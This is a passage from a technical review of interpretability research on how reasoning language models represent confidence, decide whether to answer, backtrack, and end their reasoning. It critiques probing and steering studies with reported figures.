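Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) did perform a joint ablation in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, though in Gemma and for a different behaviour. They showed Gemma its own answer, asked whether it was correct, then asked for a second answer. Gemma endorsed 98 percent of its correct answers and 68 percent of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5 percent on the first answer to 79.2 percent on the second.

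Among the wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.74), but token log-probabilities did not (0.48). A probe at the newline reached 0.96, against 0.72 for the best combination of outputs. To test for a causal role, the researchers measured error detection as $d'$, the separation between the model's verdicts on correct and wrong answers.

| Condition in Gemma 3 27B | $d'$ |
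|---|---|
| Normal run | 1.17 |
| Answer corrupted | 0.09 |
| Answer corrupted, its last token restored at layer 15 | 1.23 |
| Answer corrupted, newline restored at layer 30 | 0.89 |
| Newline ablated, any layer | within about 0.06 of normal |
| Last answer token ablated at layer 27 | 0.82 |
| Last answer token and newline ablated at layer 27 | 0.31 |

Restoring the newline recovered 74 percent of error detection, but ablating it alone had no effect. When the answer's last token was also ablated, ablating the newline caused a large further loss, so the two positions apparently store overlapping information. Running only the single ablation would have led to the wrong conclusion that the newline plays no part.

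Kumaran and colleagues also argue that the newline's activation indicates which errors the model can fix. The evidence is weak in Gemma. Among the 856 wrong answers that the model changed, a probe predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of 0.61, while predictions from the model's outputs were no better than chance. The probe reached 0.77 in Qwen 2.5 7B. They suggest that reasoning models may have learned to use such a signal to trigger backtracking, but their experiments on short factual answers do not test this.

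### Deciding whether to answer

If confidence is part of how a model controls its behaviour, it should also affect whether the model answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an extra option for abstaining. Without steering, Gemma 3 27B abstained on 28.2 percent of them. At the last token of the prompt, the strongest steering toward low confidence raised the rate to 66.5 percent, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0 percent.

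This large effect is less informative than it appears, because the direction could simply favour answering over abstaining. The researchers built it by contrasting questions where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with questions where the margin was small. They also attribute 67 percent of the effect to a redistribution of confidence, measured as the shift in probability from abstaining toward the best answer. When a model picks its most probable option, that shift almost determines whether it abstains, so this analysis cannot show that confidence is a separate stage before the decision.

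The behavioural results do not have this problem. The models first answered the questions without an option to abstain, then rated their confidence in a separate pass. In all four models, including GPT-4o, these ratings predicted whether the model would later abstain, even after the researchers accounted for the probability of the chosen answer. But the ratings were worse than that probability at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

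### What stated confidence measures

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) concludes that a model's confidence rating reflects its readiness to stand by an answer more than the answer's chance of being correct. The models answered a question, rated their confidence, and then decided whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across eight models, the ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. They also predicted the decision better in 15 of 16 combinations of a reasoning model and a benchmark.

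A gap alone would not establish the conclusion, because one would also appear if the rating were only a noisy estimate of correctness and the model withheld any answer rated below some threshold. The rating would then predict the decision perfectly but correctness only roughly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that the chosen answer's probability could predict. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This test is less reliable in the reasoning models, because the probability of the final answer token reflects little of the uncertainty in a long trace.

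The activations of Gemma 4 31B at the newline show the same pattern. One probe used these activations to predict whether the model would withhold its answer, before the prompt had mentioned that option, with an AUROC of 0.94. Another predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost orthogonal. Some of this difference is expected, since the decision to withhold depends on the model's own state, while correctness depends on facts the model may not have. Steering provides firmer evidence. Kumaran removed the part of the stated-confidence direction that it shared with the direction for answer probability, and pushing toward low confidence along the remaining direction still made Gemma withhold more answers.

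*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) also separates accuracy from stated confidence, finding nearly orthogonal directions for the two. Moving along the confidence direction changed the confidence the model reported. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* makes a good case that the newline controls the rating, but calling what the newline stores an "estimated probability of being right" would therefore claim too much. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), probes on hidden states reach AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence is nearly uninformative, so poor ratings do not imply that the network lacks better information.

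### Probes for correct answers inside a trace

Zhang and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether a reasoning model's activations encode the correctness of its intermediate answers. They split traces into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract each chunk's answer and judge whether it was correct. They then trained a small probe on the last layer's activation at each chunk's final token. For the distilled Llama model, the AUROC was 0.84 on the MATH dataset and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on MATH scored 0.83 on school-level word problems but only 0.63 on the logic puzzles, so it had not learned a fully general signal of correctness.

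On MATH, the researchers stopped the distilled Llama model at the first answer that the probe rated at least 85 percent likely to be correct. This cut about 24 percent of the tokens, with accuracy of 88.2 percent instead of 88.6. Like the probe's accuracy, this saving does not establish that the model itself fails to use the information the probe detects. Steering along the probe's direction, or swapping activations between correct and incorrect answers, would test this, but the study includes no such intervention.

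A probe could also succeed partly by recognising easy problems. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) balanced its examples by difficulty and could still predict the outcome from the first few tokens of reasoning. At that stage the model has usually not proposed an answer, so the prediction cannot come from checking one. (Other probes recover the answer itself before the model states it.)

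More recent work changes what the probe has to predict. A trace that contains a mistake may still lead to a correct answer, so *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) samples many continuations from points along the trace and trains some of its probes on the share that reach a correct answer. *ChainSearch* (2026) trains small models from scratch on an artificial search task, where researchers can determine at each step whether a solution can still be reached without backtracking. It both decodes correctness signals and intervenes on them.

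*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains a probe on the results of an intervention. The intervention copies a hidden state from a written chain of thought into a run where the model answers directly, and the probe learns to predict whether the copied state recovers the answer. On average, 17 percent of states did so in Llama 3.1 8B and 28 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B. The probe predicts a causal effect in the direct run, but the original chain of thought may have reached its answer without depending on that state.

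## A confidence direction that changes backtracking

Cheng and colleagues tested whether confidence affects a reasoning model's choice to stop or continue. They fitted a direction to the confidence a model states after its answer proposals. They then added this direction to the activations at the end of a proposal, where the model makes that choice, and measured how likely the model then was to write a hesitation token. They used Olmo 3 32B and Qwen 3 32B, whose training included reinforcement learning, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained on R1's traces.

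### Many proposals, one answer

The researchers sampled four traces per question, for up to 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, three of mathematics problems and two of multiple-choice questions. A language model judge identified the answer proposals. For mathematics, it first listed every answer proposed in a trace. A program then tagged each sentence containing one of those answers, and the judge selected the sentences that were proposals. A tentative guess that the answer is 5 doesn't count unless it is followed by a decision to go with 5. The researchers checked by hand that the selection included the last proposal of each trace.

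The researchers compared the judge with their own labels on 60 Olmo traces. In mathematics, 91 percent of the sentences it selected were proposals, and it found 79 percent of all proposals. For multiple-choice questions, the figures were 87 and 91 percent. The researchers had used the same traces to refine the judge's instructions, so it may do worse on others. If the mathematics figures hold in general, the mathematics traces contain about 16 percent more proposals than reported.

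Olmo proposed an answer 10.2 times per trace on average, Qwen 6.9 times and the distilled model 5.7 times. But 84 percent of Olmo's traces, 89 percent of Qwen's and 88 percent of the distilled model's contained only one distinct answer. The averages somewhat overstate how often the models rechecked their answers, because two consecutive sentences that state the answer count as two proposals.

Other studies find similar redundancy. *First Try Matters* examined eight reasoning models and found that more than 90 percent of the passages between one candidate answer and the next left the answer unchanged. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that 41 to 52 percent of the reasoning tokens in five models came after the earliest step at which the model's trial answer matched its final one. Since a model usually continues past the same answer several times before stopping on it, the answer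 alone cannot explain why the model stops when it does.

### Fitting the two directions

To measure confidence at a proposal, Cheng and colleagues append their unfinished sentence about confidence and take the average of the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the model's probability for each. If the model gives 7 and 9 a probability of 0.5 each, its stated confidence is 8. They call a proposal high-confidence if it is above the median and low-confidence if it is below. From 100 proposals of each kind, they compute

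$$v_{\mathrm{conf}} = \frac{1}{|M^+|}\sum_{p\in M^+} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|M^-|}\sum_{q\in M^-} h(q),$$

where $M^+$ and $M^-$ are the high- and low-confidence proposals and $h$ is the activation at the last token of the appended sentence. For comparison they compute a commitment direction, $v_{\mathrm{commit}}$, by subtracting the average activation at mid-trace proposals from the average at final ones. These activations come from the last token of the proposal itself.

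They repeated this for each benchmark and at two points in every layer. The confidence directions from different benchmarks had cosine similarities of at least 0.85. The proposals ranked almost identically when they asked for confidence on a scale to 100, or as low, medium or high.

The strength α is in units of the residual stream's average length, so α = 1 adds a vector as long as the average stream vector. This is very strong steering compared with the abstention experiments of Kumaran and colleagues, where the largest edit was 6 percent of the stream's length.

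### The transfer works in one direction

Cheng and colleagues tested both directions on about 500 proposals per model, roughly half of them final. They steered at a single token, once toward confidence or commitment and once away from it. The table gives the gap between the two results for the best direction of each kind and for two control directions, explained below.

| Direction fitted to | Hesitation probability: Olmo | Qwen | Distilled | Stated confidence (0–9): Olmo | Qwen | Distilled |
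|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Stated confidence, with positions matched | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Commitment | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Hesitation probability | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The confidence direction changed the probability of a hesitation token about as much as the commitment direction did. In Olmo, adding the confidence direction lowered the probability by 0.22, and subtracting it raised the probability by 0.36. But the commitment direction had little effect on stated confidence.

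Although the gaps are similar, the commitment direction lowered the hesitation probability more than the confidence direction did at mid-trace proposals, where the model usually needs a push to stop. The commitment direction lowered it by 0.50 in Olmo, 0.41 in Qwen and 0.60 in the distilled model, compared with 0.37, 0.37 and 0.52 for the confidence direction. The confidence figures also come from the best of five directions for each model. The weakest confidence direction in Olmo, fitted to science questions, had a gap of only 0.24.

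Confidence tends to rise along a trace, so a direction fitted to it might only separate late proposals from early ones. To test this, the researchers refitted the direction using high- and low-confidence proposals from similar positions, and 89 percent of the effect on hesitation remained. They also fitted a direction to the hesitation probability itself. That direction had the largest effect on hesitation but hardly changed stated confidence, so the confidence direction is not just a hesitation direction.

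The study reports no controls using a random direction of equal norm or a direction fitted to shuffled confidence labels. Every direction in the table changes hesitation considerably, so it is hard to tell how much an arbitrary vector with the same norm as the residual stream would change it. The opposite effects of adding and subtracting the direction don't rule out a similar effect from an arbitrary vector, because almost any small edit has the opposite effect when its sign is reversed.

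### What the asymmetry implies about cause

One explanation is that confidence comes earlier in the computation than the decision to stop. Suppose that the network holds a confidence $c$, and that later layers combine it with other influences $e$, such as the length of the trace, into a readiness to stop $r$:

$$r = c + e, \qquad \text{logit of "Wait"} = -r, \qquad \text{stated confidence} = c.$$

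Adding 1 to either $c$ or $r$ lowers the logit by 1, but only the change to $c$ affects the stated confidence, raising it by 1. The table shows this pattern. The best layers in Olmo also fit this order, with layer 23 for the confidence direction and layer 43 for the commitment direction, although in the distilled model both were at layer 46.

But the asymmetry could have a simpler cause. The logit lens suggests that the commitment direction acts close to the output. Its negative side promotes words such as "However" and "But", and in Olmo its positive side promotes the beginning of the end-of-thinking token. A direction that mainly raises the scores of such tokens would have little effect on a digit, regardless of where confidence comes in the computation.

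Cheng and colleagues' reverse test also used an unfavourable position, adding the commitment direction at the end of the sentence about confidence, just before the digit. If these models assess an answer soon after stating it, as Gemma appears to, a fairer test would add the direction where the model proposes its answer, then ask for its confidence.

The confidence direction might represent approval in general rather than the model's assessment of its own answer, since in Olmo it promotes "flawless" on one side and "questionable" on the other. A general approval direction could still affect backtracking, because disapproving text often continues with "But". Researchers could test this by fitting a direction to favourable and unfavourable film reviews and checking whether that direction changes backtracking as much.

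In the layers around the confidence direction's best site, its cosine similarity with the commitment direction averaged 0.028 and never exceeded 0.122. Unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have cosines of 0.01 to 0.02 in absolute value. At the average similarity, steering with α = 1 moves the activation along the commitment direction by only about 3 percent of the stream's length. Overlap with the commitment direction at the same layer therefore can't explain much of the confidence direction's effect, though later layers could still convert the confidence direction into the commitment direction. A researcher could test this by adding the confidence direction at layer 23 of Olmo, holding the activation's component along the commitment direction at its usual value at layer 43, and checking whether the effect on "Wait" disappears.

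### A similar direction from a guessing game

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction with similar effects in Qwen3-8B without asking about confidence. They used conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They computed the direction from the first paragraph after the player discovers the rule, taking the average activation after the point where the paragraph satisfies the rule and subtracting the average before it.

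On competition mathematics, steering toward high value made Qwen more likely to say that a partial solution would succeed and less likely to backtrack. Steering toward low value did the opposite. When the question was instead whether the solution would be incorrect, steering had the reverse effect on "yes" answers, so the direction does not simply promote agreement. In unsteered traces, the value also fell sharply just before backtracking, though this is only a correlation.

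The result did not carry over to a distilled model. In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) rebuilt the value direction in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and compared it with their own direction, which separates the parts of a trace before and after the model's probability for the right answer settles at a high level. With edits of equal size, steering strength correlated with trace length at −0.60 for their own direction and 0.09 for the value direction. Their copy of the value direction separated its own test examples less well than the original did, which may partly explain the failure to replicate.

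A related experiment, which trained the model to reproduce steered activations, included a random direction as a control. Training with the researchers' own direction shortened the reasoning by about a quarter. The value direction shortened it by 2 to 4 percent, and a random direction lengthened it by 3 to 10 percent. An arbitrary disturbance is therefore unlikely to explain shorter traces, at least in this model, but it could still explain longer ones.

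### Confident words and confident activations

A model may stop reasoning because its proposal sounds confident. To compare the effects of wording and activations, Cheng and colleagues took mid-trace proposals that the model had followed with a hesitation word. They replaced the proposal with a confident sentence such as "Therefore, my final answer is X", appended such a sentence, or steered the activations at the proposal's last token. Without these interventions, 3 to 11 percent of the traces ended within 128 tokens, and the hesitation probability was 83 to 86 percent. The table shows the changes from these baselines in percentage points.

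| Intervention | Ended within 128 tokens: Olmo | Qwen | Distilled | Hesitation probability: Olmo | Qwen | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with a confident sentence | +3.0 | +6.6 | +15.2 | +1.0 | +0.9 | −6.2 |
| Append a neutral sentence | +6.2 | +18.2 | +23.8 | +6.3 | −3.4 | −10.8 |
| Append a confident sentence | +15.9 | +27.3 | +44.2 | −2.7 | −13.9 | −31.0 |
| Steer with α = 1 | +10.5 | +15.6 | +26.2 | −47.9 | −70.3 | −70.8 |

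The researchers' conclusion that steering is more reliable than changing the words holds for the hesitation probability, but appending a confident sentence ended the reasoning more often than steering did in all three models. Repetition accounts for part of this, since even the neutral "So the answer is X" had a sizeable effect.

The table also shows that suppressing hesitation often doesn't make the model commit to an answer. In Qwen, steering reduced the hesitation probability from 83 to about 13 percent, but only about 22 percent of the traces ended within 128 tokens. In most of the others, the model presumably continued without an opening "Wait" or "But". The next-token probability used for the main result is therefore a rather loose proxy for whether the model will stop.

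It was harder to make a model doubt a final proposal by editing the text. Without any intervention, Qwen ended its reasoning within 256 tokens of such a proposal about 98 percent of the time. Steering with α = −1 lowered this by 27.8 points, replacing the proposal with a doubtful sentence lowered it by 15.8, and appending a doubtful sentence lowered it by 4.6.

### Effects on whole traces

Cheng and colleagues tested stopping more directly by letting the models continue from a proposal and steering at every new token. After mid-trace proposals, steering toward confidence shortened the rest of the response by an average of 1,323 tokens and led to 4.2 fewer further proposals. Steering away from confidence added 2,511 tokens and 4.7 proposals. Accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less. The researchers appear to have chosen each model's steering strength using these same results,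 which makes the figures somewhat favourable.

The range of useful strengths was narrow. In Qwen, α = 0.25 shortened the remaining text by 618 tokens, but α = 0.75 lengthened it by 2,170 and lowered accuracy by 14 points. At α = −0.5, accuracy fell by 41 points.

The small average change in accuracy combines gains and losses. The researchers looked separately at proposals where the model could plausibly end with a different result, because other proposals or traces for the same question had reached one. Pooling their counts for the three models gives these shares.

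| Steering after the proposal | Wrong proposals that led to a right answer | Right proposals that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 9% |
| Toward confidence | 13% | 7% |
| Away from confidence | 18% | 11% |

The differences are small, but they suggest that steering toward confidence makes a model keep its current answer, right or wrong. This fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. In Gemma 4, the activations just after an answer fell into two fairly distinct groups along a direction that predicts this decision. The smaller group contained 15.7 percent of the answers, and the model later withheld 15.3 percent. If stated confidence partly reflects readiness to commit to an answer, steering along a direction fitted to it should affect whether the model commits.

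Finally, the researchers steered without knowing where the proposals would appear, using α = 0.1 either from the start of the response or after 5,000 tokens. The table shows averages over the five benchmarks.

| Model | From the start: length | Accuracy | After 5,000 tokens: length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | −15.2% | −2.3 points | −7.1% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen | −8.4% | −0.4 points | −3.0% | +0.4 points |
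| Distilled | −20.0% | −1.2 points | −10.4% | −0.7 points |

Olmo showed the clearest loss of accuracy. Its score on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8 to 75.8 percent when it was steered from the start, a difference of six answers out of 120. The 95 percent confidence interval for that change runs from a loss of 13.3 points to a gain of 2.5. With delayed steering, Olmo scored 79.2 percent on AIME. Its average loss over all five benchmarks when steered from the start is better established, because the interval excludes zero. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early steering makes the model overconfident at steps where backtracking would have helped.

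### Whether the models normally use the direction

If the models ordinarily use this direction to decide when to stop, the activation's component along it should be higher at final proposals than at mid-trace ones. Cheng and colleagues measured this component for each direction in unsteered traces and calculated its rank correlation with commitment. The correlation could not exceed 0.87 because commitment is a yes-or-no outcome.

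| Measure at the proposal | Olmo | Qwen | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment direction | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Confidence direction | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Stated confidence | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

In Olmo and Qwen, the confidence direction tracked commitment better than the stated confidence it was fitted to. The difference was greatest in traces with wrong answers, where stated confidence was almost unrelated to stopping but the direction correlated with it at 0.36 and 0.58. Position may explain part of this relationship, because final proposals always come last and these correlations do not control for position.

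In the distilled model the correlation was zero, even though steering with the confidence direction changed hesitation more there than in the other two models. A large steering effect is therefore poor evidence that a model normally uses a direction to decide when to stop. The direction's natural value did correlate with the hesitation probability in this model, at −0.46. Both results can hold if the value is low at mid-trace proposals followed by "Wait", high at mid-trace proposals followed by something else, and intermediate at final proposals. The zero correlation also fits Hu and colleagues' graphs, where no uncertainty feature contributed to "Wait" in a smaller distilled Qwen model.

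Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may strengthen the link between confidence and stopping. Their comparison uses one distilled model and two others from different families, so differences other than the training method could explain the result. Measuring the correlation in successive checkpoints of one model during training would be a better test.

In some unsteered traces, the model ends without apparent confidence, commenting on how long it has spent and settling for its current answer. The researchers conclude that high confidence may be sufficient for commitment but not necessary. They also state that steering does not guarantee that models naturally use the direction to the same extent. They cite Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), whose *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves that a steered activation almost never exactly equals one produced by a real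 prompt.

A training experiment offers some evidence that doesn't depend on steering. In *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) trained four models to predict a confidence score just before "Wait" in their own traces. The score was the average probability the model gave to the tokens of a trial answer. The training didn't reward shorter reasoning, yet the models later used 10 to 19 percent fewer tokens on average, with no statistically significant change in accuracy. Shuffled confidence labels produced smaller savings or none, so the content of the labels mattered. However, the training may have created the link between confidence and stopping rather than revealed an existing one. It also left the mix of reasoning behaviours largely unchanged, so the savings did not come specifically from less backtracking.

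Swapping naturally occurring values would test more directly whether the models ordinarily use the confidence direction. Researchers could pair proposals that a model accepted with ones it reconsidered, swap only the activations' components along that direction, and count how often the outcomes change. In Olmo and Qwen, the correlations suggest that the swap should make the model more likely to backtrack from the accepted proposals. In the distilled model, where the natural values are unrelated to stopping, the swap should make little difference on average.

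## What ends the reasoning

A reasoning trace ends only when the model writes the end-of-thinking token. Cheng and colleagues made Qwen 3 32B much less likely to write "Wait" after proposing an answer, but most of its traces still continued. Some researchers look for the token's cause in an answer the model has already settled on, and others in an internal measure of progress through the trace. When researchers insert the token themselves, some models keep reasoning after it.

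### Answers that a probe can read early

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how early an unfinished trace reveals the model's final answer. It tested the full DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of four-option questions: MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests recall, and the harder GPQA Diamond.

The researchers compared three ways of predicting the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token so far, takes a weighted average of their activations, and predicts the answer from that average. In forced answering, the researchers cut the trace off and make the model choose an option immediately. A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the trace up to the same point and picks the option the model seems to favour, or none.

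On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of R1's traces, well before the monitor, and the probe was right 88 percent of the time averaged over all positions. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together, and the probe averaged 68 percent. The researchers summarise the contrast with the difference between the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy, which for R1 is 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. Because the methods converge by the end of the trace, this difference mostly reflects the probe's lead at the start. The researchers call reasoning with a large lead "performative". For GPT-OSS the figures are 0.435 and 0.227, a much weaker contrast between easy and hard questions.

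A linear probe on a single token reached only 32 percent accuracy, with chance at about 28, so the answer is not readable at every position. Boppana and colleagues also trained an attention probe on random labels, which scored 28 percent. They take this as evidence that the real probe reads the answer from the activations rather than working it out itself. But a probe trained on random labels learns nothing that could help with new questions, so it would score at chance whether the real probe reads the answer or works it out. Forced answering is better evidence because the model itself gives the answer early.

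The probe's results are also evidence on whether backtracking is a reflex. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or more throughout. The monitor flagged backtracks, reconsiderations or sudden realisations in 2.0 percent of the steps in these traces and 4.5 percent of the steps in the others. According to the abstract, such events occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in confidence, which overstates a ratio of about two to one. Hard questions may also cause both the doubt and the rechecking. Within a trace, the researchers found no consistent link between when the doubt occurred and when the rechecking did.

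Ending R1's reasoning once the probe was confident enough saved 68 percent of the tokens on MMLU-Redux, with a confidence threshold of 95 percent, and 50 percent on GPQA Diamond, with a threshold of 80 percent. Both kept 97 percent of the original accuracy. The abstract gives savings of up to 80 and 30 percent, respectively. These tests used the probe's prediction as the answer, so the model never had to stop reasoning and write one.

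Long redundant traces also make almost any stopping rule look good. *DyCon* (2026) used a language model to find the first step where the correct answer appears in the text, and the median position was 33 percent of the way through the trace for QwQ-32B and 43 percent for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The random gate in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) is a useful control. It draws a number between 0 and 1 at each step and stops the reasoning when the number passes a threshold. A probe should save more tokens than this gate at equal accuracy.

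### A direction for progress through the trace

Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, fitted a direction to position in the trace. They collected traces on mathematics problems from the distilled Qwen 32B and Llama 8B models and labelled token $j$ of an $N$-token trace with $p_j = j/N$. They then fitted a vector θ to the last layer's activations by least squares:

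$$\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\sum_j\bigl(\theta^{\mathsf T}h_j - p_j\bigr)^2.$$

On new traces, the predicted progress $\theta^{\mathsf T}h$ rises roughly with the true position, but it often drops when the model starts to verify its answer by another method. Steering replaces $h$ with $h+\alpha\theta$, which raises the predicted progress by $\alpha\|\theta\|^2$.

The main results count correct answers within a token limit. These are the counts for MATH-500, with α = 100 for steering.

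| Model | Method | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | Unsteered | 36 | 154 | 278 |
| | Steered | 100 | 201 | 284 |
| | Prompt asks for concise reasoning | 53 | 211 | 316 |
| | Concise prompt and steering | 148 | 256 | 300 |
| Llama 8B | Unsteered | 6 | 47 | 112 |
| | Steered | 26 | 70 | 102 |
| | Prompt asks for concise reasoning | 50 | 107 | 153 |
| | Concise prompt and steering | 91 | 124 | 142 |

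Steering helped most when the token limit would have cut off an unsteered trace before it reached an answer. At 2,048 tokens, steering barely improved Qwen's accuracy and reduced Llama's, and adding it to the concise prompt lowered both scores. The paper's claim that steering improves accuracy therefore holds mainly for tight limits. Steering more clearly saves tokens. With the concise prompt, it shortened Llama's average response on school-level word problems from about 500 tokens to under 350.

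Eisenstadt and colleagues conclude that the direction is an active control signal in the model's computation. This is hard to establish because their edit, like the one in the main experiments of Fang and colleagues, is so close to the output. Activations late in a trace tend to produce phrases such as "Final Answer", so a direction fitted to lateness will promote those phrases whether or not the network tracks its progress. The baselines are prompts and repeated sampling, so they don't test whether a random direction of the same length would also shorten the text.

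The length of a trace is partly predictable before it begins. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, trained linear probes on the activation at the start-of-thinking token to predict how many reasoning tokens would follow. The predicted and actual numbers had a correlation above 0.8 in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. To get steering vectors, they subtracted the mean activation for the easiest level of MATH problems from the mean for each of the four harder levels. The four vectors had cosine similarities of about 0.99 and grew longer with difficulty. Subtracting the same baseline would by itself make the vectors somewhat similar, but the cosine would be only about 0.5 if the levels differed in unrelated ways.

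Adding the average of these vectors lengthened the reasoning, and subtracting it shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy. A moderate addition raised the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 50.4 to 55.0 percent. Steering also changed the logit of the end-of-thinking token.

Sheng and colleagues interpret this as a plan for the length of the reasoning, but length can be predictable without being planned. The number of digits in a multiplication predicts how long the working will be, even if nobody decides the length beforehand. Since the researchers fitted the direction to difficulty, it may represent difficulty, and the model may work longer on problems that seem hard.

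### What raises the end-of-thinking token

*The Termination Circuit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to trace which components of Qwen3-1.7B produce the logit of the token that ends the reasoning. One late MLP layer supplied about 40 percent of the logit, and eight components supplied 71 percent. The token stayed very unlikely through most of the reasoning, then abruptly became likely when the model wrote its final answer sentence.

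The most informative test was to insert sentences into the middle of a trace. The answer counts as settled once the model would give the correct answer if forced to answer then or at any later point.

| Inserted sentence | Traces where the end-of-thinking token was the most likely next token |
|---|---|
| The model's own final answer, after the answer is settled | 94% |
| The model's own final answer, before the answer is settled | 16% |
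| The same sentence with a different number | 8% |
| The answer to a different problem | 19% |
| A sentence that gives no answer | 0% |

Changing only the number makes a large difference, so the token does not depend only on the sentence's form. The post concludes that late MLPs compare the written answer with one the model has already computed internally. But the number may already appear in the working by then, so the MLPs could be comparing the answer with that text instead. Inserting the answer at a point where a probe can read it, but before it appears in the trace, would distinguish these explanations.

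The comparison also can't be the whole explanation for larger models, because those that Cheng and colleagues studied usually kept reasoning after reaching the same answer several times. The wording of the inserted sentence may matter too, since it was unusually explicit and had the answer in a box.

Ablating the four most important MLPs prevented the model from stopping, and patching in the full state from the real stopping point transferred the decision to stop in about 99 percent of cases. Both results follow almost automatically from intervening so close to the output. More surprisingly, the best single direction recovered only about 20 percent of the patch's effect, which suggests that searching for one "stop" feature in this model would miss most of the signal.

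*NEAT* (2026) looks for individual neurons, selecting those that raise the token's probability and are active mainly late in the trace. This selection does not establish that they respond to a finished answer. Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, use the token's probability directly. At the end of each sentence, they stop the reasoning if

$$\log\frac{P(\text{most likely other token})}{P(\text{end-of-thinking token})}\le\tau.$$

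With τ = 0.1, the setting used for most of the models, the end-of-thinking token must be at least 90 percent as likely as the most likely other token for the rule to end the reasoning. On mathematics and science questions, the rule cut the reasoning tokens of six models by 8 to 30 percent on average. Accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points in four of the models but fell by 1.7 and 4.0 points in the other two.

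These savings are small compared with what was possible in hindsight. When Song and colleagues inserted the token after every sentence of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's traces and picked the best stopping point for each problem, reasoning tokens fell by 72 percent and accuracy rose by 8 percent. Choosing in hindsight overstates the possible savings, because it includes any point where the model happened to answer correctly. Still, the token often seems to remain unlikely long after the model could have answered.

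### Reasoning that continues after a forced stop

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines early stopping as cutting a trace at some position, adding an end-of-thinking intervention, and letting the model answer from there. This procedure does not guarantee that the text after the intervention contains only an answer. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that models sometimes continue reasoning in the answer section and then write a second end-of-thinking token.

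The tests covered four models, five benchmarks and two stopping methods. DEER stops the reasoning at a "Wait" if the model gives a trial answer with confidence above 0.95. DynaSoR requests a trial answer every 256 tokens and stops the reasoning when three in a row agree. The table gives the share of responses with a second token, averaged over the benchmarks. The last two columns concern an intervention that raises attention to the inserted token.

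| Model | Method | All responses | Early stops only | All responses, attention raised | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DEER | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | +5.5 points |
| | DynaSoR | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.0% | +5.9 points |
| Qwen3-14B | DEER | 1.3% | 1.7% | 0.2% | −0.3 points |
| | DynaSoR | 2.8% | 3.4% | 1.5% | +1.2 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DEER | 16.3% | 22.1% | 3.8% | +1.8 points |
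| | DynaSoR | 28.4% | 43.3% | 13.0% | −4.0 points |
| QwQ-32B | DEER | 33.9% | 45.6% | 28.0% | −2.1 points |
| | DynaSoR | 22.8% | 24.7% | 14.8% | −3.9 points |

When a model ended its reasoning unprompted, it never wrote a second end-of-reasoning token. When DEER stopped the reasoning early, the distilled 14-billion-parameter model sometimes did so on MATH-500, and the rate rose to about 40 percent when DEER had removed more than nine tenths of the reasoning.

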